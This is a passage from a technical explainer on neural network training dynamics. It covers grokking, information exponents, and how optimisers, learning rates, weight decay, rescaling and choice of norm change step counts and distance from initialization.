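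In the product model, a weaker mode corresponds to a lower target. Starting from an output of 0.000001, the model takes 6.9 units of time to reach half of a target of 1 and ends up at a distance of 1.00 from initialization. With a target of 0.25, it takes 24.9 units of time to get halfway but ends up at a distance of only 0.50. The weaker mode takes more than three times as long to learn, even though it is closer to initialization. In a lazy network, the time needed to halve the error would not depend on the size of the target.

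### How many steps a random start needs

High-dimensional inputs can also make these starting values small, even when the weights are not. Suppose each input is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution, and the correct output depends only on z, a single weighted sum of those numbers. A neuron has to find the direction in input space defined by the weights in z. Let m be the neuron's overlap with that direction, which is 1 when the neuron points along it and 0 when it is at right angles. A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, so a network with 10,000 inputs starts with m near 0.01.

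Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many steps SGD needs to leave this region when each step uses one new example. They write the expected loss as a sum of powers of m and define the information exponent, k, as the lowest power that appears. If the neuron and the target apply the same function, k is 1 when that function is z, 2 when it is z² − 1 and 3 when it is z³ − 3z.

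A rough calculation shows where the step count comes from.

1. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to m^(k−1). This is also how fast each weight grows in a product of k equal weights, so an exponent of 2 gives exponential growth, and an exponent of 3 gives the longer plateaus of the three-weight model.
2. For k of 3 or more, growing from 1/√d to a sizeable overlap takes a time of about d^((k−2)/2).
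3. Each example also adds noise in all d directions. With a learning rate of η and a neuron of fixed length, this shrinks m by a fraction of about η²d per step. The useful part of the step, η·m^(k−1), only wins if η is below about m^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) at the start.
4. Dividing the time by this learning rate gives about d^(k−1) steps.

The number of steps is about d when the exponent k is 1 and about d·log d when k is 2. With 1,000 inputs and ignoring constants, SGD needs about 1,000 steps for k = 1, 7,000 for k = 2, a million for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4. Ben Arous and colleagues found that when k is 2 or more, SGD spends most of these steps in the initial search and progresses quickly once the overlap is substantial.

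The minimal distance from initialization is about the same for all these tasks, even though their step counts differ by a factor of a million. A neuron of length 1 starts almost at right angles to the target direction, so it is about 1.4 away whatever the exponent is.

A target that depends on several directions can be easier to learn than its hardest part would be on its own. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz measure this with leap complexity. For inputs that are each 1 or −1, the target is written as a sum of products of inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3 on its own, but the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds a single input to those the network has already found.

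They conjecture that SGD needs about d² steps when the leap is 1 or 2, and d raised to the leap when it is larger, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for normally distributed inputs and networks with one hidden layer, using a modified form of SGD. With 1,000 inputs, learning x₁x₂x₃ alone would take on the order of a billion steps, while learning the sum that contains it would take about a million. The number of steps needed to reach a behaviour can therefore depend on what else the network is learning at the same time.

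Both theories assume that SGD sees each example only once, but most training on a fixed dataset reuses examples. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi et al., 2024) shows that this difference matters, because for many targets with a high exponent or leap, two steps on the same large batch are enough to give the network a substantial overlap with the right directions.

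The example of y = z³ − 3z shows how this is possible. The average of y·z is zero, so a first gradient step that compares the labels with z has no signal on average. The step also changes the network's output on the examples it used, by an amount that depends on their labels. When SGD returns to those examples, the gradient contains powers of y as well as y itself. The average of y³·z is 324, so the gradient now has a signal in the right direction. The difficulty that a high information exponent describes therefore depends on how SGD is run as well as on the target.

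### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early and only learn to handle new data much later. Power and colleagues named this grokking in 2022. In their best-known example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible problems. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

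Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as a change of regime. The network starts out lazy and fits the training data with its initial features, which do not suit the task. Feature learning continues slowly after the training loss is already low, and eventually produces a solution that also works on new data. They argue that a delay appears when three conditions hold:

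- The labels lie mostly outside the fast modes of the starting kernel.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that the training loss and the loss on new data fall together.
- The network starts in the lazy regime.

They support this with experiments on handwritten digits, one-layer transformers, and networks trained to imitate other networks.

Adding weight decay to the small model of Woodworth and colleagues reproduces the delay in a form one can calculate by hand. The training example again has inputs of 2 and 1 and a target of 2, and the correct rule is to use only the first input. The weights start at α = 10, the loss is half the squared error, and weight decay shrinks every weight at a rate of 0.001. Decay has the same effect here as gradually lowering the initialization scale, so the solution drifts from the lazy one to the sparse one.

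| Training time | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2,300 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 3,450 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 4,600 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5,750 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The network fits its training example almost immediately and keeps fitting it. Its output for a new input, (0, 1), should be 0, but it stays near 0.4 for more than 2,000 units of time and then falls over the next 3,000 or so.

The distances in this example are even more lopsided than the times. The lazy fit is 0.032 from the starting weights, and the nearest weights with β = (1, 0), which give the right answer on every input, are 0.035 away. Gradient flow stops at the lazy fit. Weight decay then moves the network to weights about 19 from its start, which compute nearly the same function as the nearest correct weights. In this single run, the correct behaviour has a tiny minimal distance, a large displacement and a very long training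 time.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses this two-stage pattern in general. Training first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich-regime solution through weights that fit the data. The paper describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the second stage. Without it, the improvement tends to come much later and be less sharp.

If a lazy start causes the delay, making the start less lazy should remove it. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale and larger targets, and reports that Kumar and colleagues found that such changes eliminated the delay in various settings. On this view, grokking occurs when a network starts from a poor initialization and trains long enough to overcome it.

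Other accounts focus on the size of the weights. Networks often begin to generalize when their weight norm changes. One group of researchers observed this during unstable periods when the norm rose rapidly, but in the small model above the norm falls. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the correlation between weight norm and grokking is well established, but that it is unsettled whether one causes the other. The experiments with output scale and target size count against the simplest version of the norm account, because they remove the delay without changing the size of the starting weights. They don't rule out a role for the norm later in training.

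### Was the behaviour absent, or was progress invisible?

In the product model, the output f doubles every 0.35 units of time throughout the long plateau. The loss looks flat because it barely responds to changes in f while f is very small, but a plot of the logarithm of f would show steady progress from the first step. The plateau therefore does not mean that the behaviour was absent until the end and then emerged.

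We can use the tangent kernel to look for such progress without knowing the answer in advance. At the start of the longer run, the kernel norm of the change needed to reach 0.5 is 354. After 4.6 units of time it has fallen to 3.5, although the loss has hardly changed and most of the distance remains. Fort and colleagues did something similar with real image classifiers by linearising networks at different epochs. If linearised training works much better from the middle of a plateau than from the beginning, the network has been getting closer to the behaviour in a way the loss doesn't show.

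Progress in a grokking network can also be measured before its accuracy on new problems suddenly improves. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combines the waves. The part of the network that does this developed gradually while accuracy on new problems was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with that part.

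But sometimes there is very little progress to see. With an information exponent of 3 and 10,000 inputs, a neuron's overlap with the target direction starts at about 0.01 and takes roughly half the training time to double. During that half, the neuron is barely better aligned than a random one, and only someone who already knew the target direction could detect the change. Calling the behaviour "hidden" in the network at that point would be almost uninformative, because a random direction has about the same overlap with every other target.

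The length of a plateau is poor evidence on its own of how latent a behaviour is, because it can reflect a weak signal in the task, a start close to a saddle, or a lazy start followed by slow feature learning. Repeating the run with a different initialization scale helps to distinguish these. In the product model, raising the starting output from 0.000001 to 0.01 cuts the waiting time by two-thirds but hardly changes the distance from initialization, so most of the wait was due to where training began.

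## How the optimiser and the learning rate change both counts

From the same starting weights, learning a behaviour can take thousands of steps with one optimiser and a single step with another. The two-mode example from the section on kernel norms shows how this happens. In that network, output A responds to its weight at a rate of 1, and output B responds to a different weight at a rate of 0.1. Both outputs start at 0. One behaviour raises A to 1, and the other raises B to 1.

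### Three optimisers, two behaviours

The table gives the number of steps until the error falls to 1%.

| Optimiser | Steps for A | Steps for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 44 | 4,603 | 105 |
| Sign descent, step 0.1 | 10 | 99 | 9.9 |
| Gauss-Newton, full step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The displacement is about 1 for A and 10 for B in every row, because each output depends on one weight and only one value of that weight gives an exact fit.

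Gradient descent is slow on B because the weight has to go ten times as far at a tenth of the speed.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Every weight moves by 0.1 per step in whichever direction lowers the loss, so B no longer moves more slowly than A, and the ratio of steps equals the ratio of distances. The steps don't shrink near the target, so if the best value of a weight were 0.95, the weight would jump between 0.9 and 1.0 until someone lowered the step size.

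A Gauss-Newton step solves the equations of the linearised network and makes the smallest weight change that corrects every error. That change has length 1 for A and 10 for B. In a lazy network, one full step reaches any behaviour that the linearisation can express, so all such behaviours have a step count of 1. They can still be ranked by the length of the step, which is the kernel norm. A smaller learning rate doesn't make the step counts differ. At a rate of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so A and B both take 44 steps.

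The ratio for sign descent also depends on how many weights a behaviour involves. Suppose output B responded equally to 100 weights instead of one, with the same eigenvalue and the same distance of 10. Each weight would then only have to move by 1, and they would all move at once, so B would take 10 steps, the same as A. With 10,000 weights, B would take one step and come before A. Gradient descent would need 4,603 steps in every version. (The next section treats sign descent as steepest descent under a different measure of length.)

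### Adam's steps and the distance they can cover

Adam, the most widely used relative of sign descent, keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares over a longer period. Each step changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, so its first step is almost exactly a step of sign descent with size η.

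If a weight's gradient is steady, m and √v have the same size and the weight moves by η per step. If the gradient is mostly noise, positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v. With the usual settings, the typical step then falls to about 0.23η. Steps also shrink when the gradient fades, because v still includes the larger gradients from earlier.

Multiplying the loss by 100 makes gradient descent's steps 100 times longer but leaves Adam's almost unchanged. Adam's step count therefore barely depends on the scale of the loss, which is arbitrary, but it depends more on which weights a behaviour uses.

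Since no weight moves much more than η per step, a network with p weights has a displacement after T steps of at most about

η · T · √p.

The bound is approximate because a large gradient after a long run of very small ones can produce a single step of about 3η. Multiplying the bound by 7.3 makes it strict for the usual settings. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces η·T.

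For a layer with a million weights, a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound on the distance from initialisation is 1,000. If the layer connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, its initial norm in the standard parametrisation is about 32, so the bound hardly restricts how far the weights can move. The bound is loose whenever successive steps cancel, many weights barely move, or gradients fade. If the gradients are pure noise, each weight follows a random walk and the distance is about η·√(T·p), where η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps and p is the number of weights. In this example, that is about 32.

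The bound is tightest early in training, when gradients are often steady. Ten Adam steps can then move this layer by up to 10, almost a third of its starting norm. So if a behaviour appears after ten Adam steps, that is weak evidence that it was close to the starting weights.

### One set of starting weights, four outcomes

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) compared optimisers on a network with 1,500 hidden neurons. They trained it from the same starting weights on 2,000 random inputs, with targets that depended mostly on one direction in the input. The linearised network had a test error of 0.319.

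| Optimiser | Learning rate | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 22.0 | 0.238 | One new large eigenvalue |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many new large eigenvalues |

The last column describes the weight matrix and the kernels. The learning rates for gradient descent and SGD can be this large because the loss averages over the examples and the network scales its outputs down. Wang and colleagues place the first two runs in the lazy regime and report that the weights in the other two moved far from initialization. Unchanged eigenvalues are indirect evidence of laziness, since a kernel can change while its eigenvalues stay the same. But the differences in error show that the starting weights alone don't determine whether a network learns features.

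For gradient descent, a bound on path length has been proven for the case where only the hidden layer trains and the network is wide enough relative to its inputs. The bound, which does not cover Adam, is a constant times the initial error. It does not depend on the learning rate as long as the rate stays below a set limit, so a run with a lower rate takes more steps but stays within the same distance of its initialization.

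### Learning rate times steps

When the learning rate is small, gradient descent approximates gradient flow, and the natural measure of training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The two-mode example shows where this measure fails.

| Learning rate | Steps for A | Steps for B | Rate × steps for A | Rate × steps for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 46,050 | 4.6 | 460 |
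| 0.1 | 44 | 4,603 | 4.4 | 460 |
| 1 | 1 | 459 | 1 | 459 |
| 1.9 | 44 | 241 | 84 | 458 |

Between the first two rows, the step counts change tenfold but the clock barely changes. At a learning rate of 1, A reaches its target in a single step. At 1.9 it overshoots, and its error changes sign and shrinks by only 10% at each step. Above 2, A never converges. The ratio of B's steps to A's rises from 105 to 459 and then falls to 5.5, although the network and the optimiser stay the same.

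Tuning the learning rate separately for each behaviour would remove the difference. A run that trains only B could use a learning rate of 100 and finish in one step. Step counts in this network are therefore comparable only at a shared learning rate.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. With the common fraction of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum. At small learning rates, training time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate must therefore also be multiplied by ten.

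### The catapult

In a linearised network, a learning rate above 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue makes training diverge. A real network can still train at such a rate because its kernel changes. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues named this the catapult effect in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020).

The network with two weights and output f = uv is small enough to follow by hand. Take an input of 1, a target of 0 and a loss of f²/2, and write λ = u² + v² for the kernel. One gradient step gives

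new f = f · (1 − ηλ + η²f²)

new λ = λ + ηf² · (ηλ − 4).

If ηλ is between 2 and 4, the output f grows at first, but each step also lowers λ. Once λ falls below 2/η, f can shrink. If f starts small and ηλ is above 4, both f and λ grow and training usually diverges.

Suppose u starts at 5 and v at 0.1, so that f is 0.5 and λ is about 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the size of the output grows to 4 over the first seven steps while λ falls below 20. The error is under 1% of its initial value after 14 steps, and λ ends at about 12.7. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error falls steadily and is under 1% of its initial value after 17 steps.

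The small learning rate leaves the weights 0.1 from their start, which is the minimal distance, and the large one leaves them 1.4 away. The two runs take a similar number of steps, but their displacements differ by a factor of 14, and the learning rate times the number of steps differs by a factor of about 8. Most of the displacement in the large-learning-rate run comes from the catapult, so it overstates how far the weights need to move to produce this behaviour.

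Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three phases in larger networks: lazy training at learning rates below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, the catapult at higher rates, and divergence at still higher ones. They conjecture that training in ReLU networks avoids diverging up to about 12/λ₀, and they confirm this in many cases. Wide networks also go through the catapult. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the boundary at 2/λ₀ becomes sharper as a network gets wider, and the number of steps before the catapult grows only with the logarithm of the width.

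Most of this work uses the squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the effect to two common classification losses, under conditions on how the classes separate, but leaves nonlinear networks as an open problem.

### The edge of stability

A learning rate that is safe at the start may become too large later. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness of the loss, its largest curvature in any direction. Gradient descent is stable along a direction only if the curvature there is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In their networks the sharpness rose during training until it crossed that threshold, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

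At this point the loss began to oscillate but kept falling over longer periods, and the sharpness stopped rising. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. They compare this to minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness below 2/η.

Two runs with different learning rates therefore follow roughly the same path only until the sharpness reaches the threshold for the larger rate, which is the lower of the two. After that they move through different parts of weight space, and the product of learning rate and steps no longer identifies matching points in the two runs. This product may be nearly the same in both runs when an early behaviour appears, but it may differ for a later one.

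The two-weight example shows why oscillation can reduce curvature, but it ends with a kernel of 12.7, far below its threshold of 20. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that simple models often leave such a gap, whereas deep networks finish just below the threshold. They constructed a simple function on which training also finishes just below the threshold, and proved why this happens for starting points in a large region. Theorists have not settled on one general account and are still working on it, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

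### Noise from small batches

Small batches make the gradient noisier and, for a fixed number of epochs, give the optimiser more steps. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites an earlier observation that small-batch training ends 3 to 10 times as far from initialization as large-batch training. Some of that gap comes from the number of steps. Hoffer and colleagues saw distance from initialization grow with the logarithm of the step count at every batch size. All their runs had the same number of epochs, so the small-batch runs took more steps and went farther.

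But logarithmic growth is slow, so the extra steps probably don't explain a tenfold gap in distance. Hoffer and colleagues also found slightly different growth rates for different batch sizes.

*The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) disputes the proposal that giving large batches more steps is enough to close the gap with small batches in accuracy on new data. In its experiments, training longer with huge batches lowered the training loss but never reached the accuracy of the small-batch baseline. Matching step counts across batch sizes therefore doesn't guarantee that the networks reach the same behaviour.

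### Label noise can end lazy training

Noise can also move a network long after it has fitted its data. In the two-weight network, let D = u² − v² be the imbalance between the weights, and let e be the output minus the target. A gradient step changes D to

D · (1 − η²e²).

With infinitely small steps, D stays constant. With finite steps and exact labels, it stops changing once e reaches zero. But if each step randomly adds 1 to the label or subtracts 1 from it, e never settles at zero and D keeps shrinking.

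Starting from u = 5 and v = 0.1, with a target that is 0 on average, halving D takes between 6,000 and 7,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and roughly 100 times as many at 0.001. This is because the motion depends on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, rather than the learning rate itself. As D approaches zero, both weights also approach zero, so the displacement from initialization approaches 5, although an exact fit was only 0.1 from the starting point.

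Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, prove a version of this for a network with m hidden neurons and no nonlinear function. They call the network lazy while each neuron's weights are within 1/√m of their starting values. With random errors of size σ in the labels and a small enough learning rate, every neuron very probably leaves this region by step

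384 · √(log m) / (σ² · η² · √m).

Halving the learning rate quadruples this number. The noise makes the output weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the hidden weights. Once all the weights are small, a second phase begins, in which the network behaves as if it had started from a small initialization and its neurons line up with the correct solution. The paper analyses this second phase for gradient descent without the noise.

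A network can leave the lazy regime in this sense without moving far, because if each of m neurons moves 1/√m, the displacement of the whole layer is only 1. In small experiments on 64 images from CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained without label noise had nearly the same loss curve as its linearisation. With label noise, the two curves separated clearly and the norm of the first layer fell. Sharpness-aware minimization, which takes its gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss, also separated the curves. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks or classification.

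### How long the starting scale matters

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the size of the random starting weights affects the trained network. The experiments used ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, with 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The starting weights had a standard deviation of s/√(number of inputs to the neuron), and s took 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5.

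The main experiment combined these scales with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for 6,250 runs. Every run lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that began at 0.001 and then declined. For each run, the researchers kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. They then averaged test accuracy over seeds for each s, and defined initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

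For plain SGD with a batch size of 128, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. The spread was 26.5 percentage points before rounding, and it stayed about the same when training was extended to 5,000 epochs, with one seed per setting.

At this batch size, Adam had a spread of 4.3 points. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, had 4.7, and Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, had 4.0. At a batch size of 16, Adam's spread was 1.6 points and SGD's was 22.8. Adam used no weight decay, so decay can't explain the difference.

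The starting scale also changed the step counts. With a batch size of 128, SGD needed many more epochs to reach 99.5% training accuracy from the largest weights than from the smallest. The ratio is about 7 in one of the paper's tables and about 17 in another. Adam was somewhat faster from the largest weights in both tables, so comparing starting scales by step count at this batch size would lead to opposite conclusions with the two optimisers. With a batch size of 16, Adam was somewhat slower from the largest weights.

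Part of the reason may be batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers so that multiplying the weights by a constant hardly changes the function. The gradient then shrinks in proportion as the weights grow. If the weights are 25 times as large, an SGD step is 1/25 as long, and 1/625 as long relative to the weights. An Adam step stays the same length, so relative to the weights it is 1/25 as long. The spread under SGD may therefore partly reflect how slowly the large weights could change direction, and less what the random network computed at the start.

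### What larger rates and weight decay change

Raising the initial learning rate to 0.01 reduced SGD's spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points at a batch size of 16, but only from 26.5 to 23.8 at 128. At 0.1, the spreads were 4.5 and 8.1 points, respectively. The runs with a batch size of 16 averaged only 90.8% on the training images at this rate, so their smaller spread came with a worse fit.

L2 regularisation, the most common form of weight decay, had a stronger effect. It adds a penalty of (c/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, so each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηc in addition to making the usual update. Without the gradients of the original loss, the weights after T steps would be about e^(−ηcT) times their starting size. Das and colleagues use ηcT to measure how far this shrinkage has progressed. The table gives ηcT for some of their SGD runs, ignoring the decline in the learning rate.

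| Batch size | Initial learning rate | L2 strength c | ηcT | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The spread falls as the clock value increases, with some scatter, and very different recipes with the same clock value give fairly similar results. Most of these settings have only one seed. A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, L2 regularisation and randomly altered training images reached 94.2% at both the smallest and largest starting scales.

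Weight decay makes displacement hard to interpret. At a clock value of 0.94, decay alone would move the weights by 61% of their starting norm, and at 4.7 it would move them by 99%. A run with this much decay can end very far from initialization even if the behaviour required hardly any movement.

Das and colleagues propose two more clocks. The clock for the noise in SGD is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, and the clock for Adam is the sum of the learning rates. They derive these from linear networks like the two-weight one, where plain gradient steps change the imbalance only in proportion to η², while Adam can change it in proportion to η. With SGD at a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise clock is 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000, which fits the finding that longer training made so little difference.

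In their simulations of the loss (ab − 1)², starting from a = 1 and b = 6, the learning rate changes how far the weights end from their starting point. With a rate of 0.01, gradient descent nearly preserves the imbalance between a and b and ends about 0.84 from the start, close to the minimal distance of 0.83. With a rate of 0.04, it removes most of the imbalance and ends about 4.2 away, though both runs compute the same function. Adam removes nearly all of the imbalance when the gradients are noisy, but with exact gradients it stalls after removing about a quarter, so it doesn't always erase the effect of the starting weights.

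With a batch size of 128, the deeper networks in the study had similar spreads, 24.2 points for ResNet-56 and 20.4 for ResNet-110, but this was because they failed to fit even the training images when SGD started from large weights. All the experiments used residual networks on CIFAR-10. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results and do not give a proof for such networks.

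### Which comparisons hold under a fixed recipe

A training recipe includes the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, any weight decay, the scale of the loss and the scale of the starting weights. If two behaviours share all of these and start from the same weights, their step counts show which one that recipe reaches first. The size of the ratio depends on the recipe as much as on the network, as the values of 105, 10 and 1 in the two-mode example show. The order can also change, because sign descent reaches B before A when B is spread over enough weights. Repeating the comparison with a second optimiser and a few learning rates is an easy way to test whether the order is evidence about the starting network.

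Displacements require more care to compare, even under one recipe, because decay and noise keep moving the weights for as long as training lasts. A behaviour that takes more steps to learn therefore also accumulates more unnecessary movement. This extra movement can be estimated with a control run that continues for the same number of steps on data that don't teach the behaviour. The correction should be small with small learning rates, no weight decay and little noise. In a lazy network whose outputs start near zero, the displacement of gradient descent is then close to the minimal distance, and the ratio between two behaviours' displacements no longer depends on how fast either was learned.

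## How rescaling, permutation and the choice of norm change the distance

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still be far apart in weight space. For example, a single ReLU unit with a positive incoming weight a and a positive outgoing weight b outputs abx for a positive input x and zero for a negative one. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same output on every input, but the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between them is 9.04.

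### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Rescaling also changes how far a unit is from a new behaviour. Suppose the new behaviour is to output 2 at x = 1, where the unit now outputs 1, and training uses half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Starting weights | Tangent kernel at x = 1 | Minimal distance | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.59 | about 130 |
| (10, 0.1) | about 100 | 0.10 | 1 |

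The kernel here is a² + b². From the second starting point, a small change in b is enough because the large incoming weight multiplies it. The ratio that Chizat and colleagues use to predict lazy training (error times curvature, divided by the squared gradient) is 0.5 at the first starting point and 0.01 at the second, so training also starts much lazier there, although the function is the same.

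Rescaling can also change which of two behaviours is closer to the start. Suppose we add a second unit with its own output, also starting at (1, 1), and the second behaviour is to raise that output to 3. The second behaviour is 1.04 from the start, while the first is 0.59 away. If we rescale only the second unit to (10, 0.1), the network computes the same function, but the second behaviour is now 0.20 away, closer than the first.

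*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) criticises the theory that networks generalize well when the loss is flat around their final weights. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by any positive number α and dividing the next layer by α leaves the function unchanged, so every such network has infinitely many equivalents. This rescaling divides the gradient by α in the first of these layers and multiplies it by α in the second. It also changes the curvature, so it can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without altering any prediction. A measure based on distance is open to the same objection.

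One remedy is to take the smallest distance over all equivalent versions of the two networks. The minimal distance already does this for the endpoint if the test for the behaviour depends only on outputs, because equivalent weights then all pass or all fail, and the minimal distance is measured to the closest weights that pass. The starting weights are harder to deal with. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, point out that the minimum over both networks may be difficult to compute.

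It is also useless in some networks. Take two networks with one hidden layer and one output, whose outgoing weights have matching signs. We can rescale each unit until the two networks have the same outgoing weights. If we then shrink all the incoming weights towards zero and enlarge the outgoing ones to compensate, we can make the distance between the networks as small as we like, whatever functions they compute.

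### Permuting hidden units

We can reorder the units in a hidden layer without changing the network's function by reordering the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next in the same way. Ten distinct units have about 3.6 million orderings, each at a different point in weight space. In a random layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others and has a norm of about 32, giving every row a new position moves the weights by about 45, which is the typical distance to an independent random draw.

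Permutation is less of a problem than rescaling because it does not change the kernel or the course of training. Reordering the units of the starting network leaves its distance to every behaviour unchanged. Permutation can still distort an estimate of that distance made by comparing the start with a particular network that already shows the behaviour, since that network's units may be in a different order.

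Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, tried to remove this effect from pairs of independently trained networks. Finding the best reordering exactly is too hard, so they used an approximate search. The distance between two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell only from 800 to 746, about 7%. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, it fell by 20%.

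Yet the reordering brought the loss barrier close to zero, meaning that the loss barely rose along the straight line between the two networks. Averaging the weights of the two VGG-11 networks after the reordering gave a network with 85.5% accuracy on new images. Ito and colleagues' explanation is that the reordering mainly aligned the directions in which each weight matrix stretches its inputs most, and these directions have the most influence on the function the network computes. Most of the remaining distance must then lie in directions that affect it much less. Another search method might find closer matches, but a small reduction in distance was evidently enough to nearly remove the barrier.

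### Layers whose scale does not matter

In a layer followed by batch normalization, a unit's output depends on the direction of its incoming weight vector w, but hardly on its length. If w has length 1, multiplying it by 10 moves it a distance of 9 with practically no effect on the output.

Suppose a behaviour requires w to turn by 30 degrees. The nearest weights that point in the new direction are ‖w‖ · sin 30° away, which is 0.5 if w has length 1 and 5 if it has length 10. Gradient descent also turns the longer vector more slowly, so reaching the behaviour takes about 100 times as many steps. The angle is 30 degrees in both cases, so it is a better measure for such a layer.

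Training also adds distance by making w longer. Moving along w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to w, and every plain gradient step increases w's length. If each step has length η relative to w, the length grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. With η = 0.1, w becomes about 145 times as long over 1,000 steps. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) report in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* that such growth ended in numerical overflow in an image-generating network. Their optimiser divides the weights by the growth factor at every step.

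### One per cent or fifty

Even without symmetries, the size of a weight change depends on the norm used to measure it. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

A random 10,000 × 10,000 weight matrix whose entries have a variance of 1/10,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 100 but a spectral norm of only about 2, because its size is spread over thousands of directions. In a rank-one update, all the rows are multiples of the same list of numbers. Such an update stretches inputs in a single direction, so its two norms are equal. An update of norm 1 is therefore about 1% of the original matrix in the Frobenius norm and about 50% in the spectral norm.

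The second figure better reflects what happens to an input that lines up with the update. The random matrix turns an input of length 1 into an output of length about 1, and the update adds another vector of length 1, so the change is about as large as the original output. An input in a random direction overlaps with the update by only about 0.01, so its output changes by about 1%.

Training produces the first kind of input. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* shows that a gradient step on a single example is a rank-one update aligned with that example's input to the layer. Larger batches can produce updates of higher rank, but in layers 300 neurons wide, the effective rank stayed below 10 even for large batches of CIFAR-10 images.

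The same paper tested the claim that wide networks barely move by training networks with widths from 16 to 4,096 on 200 images, once in the NTK parametrisation and once with the scaling that preserves feature learning. With the second scaling, as width grew, the relative change in the weights stayed roughly constant in the spectral norm but fell in the Frobenius norm. A small relative distance therefore doesn't prove that training was lazy.

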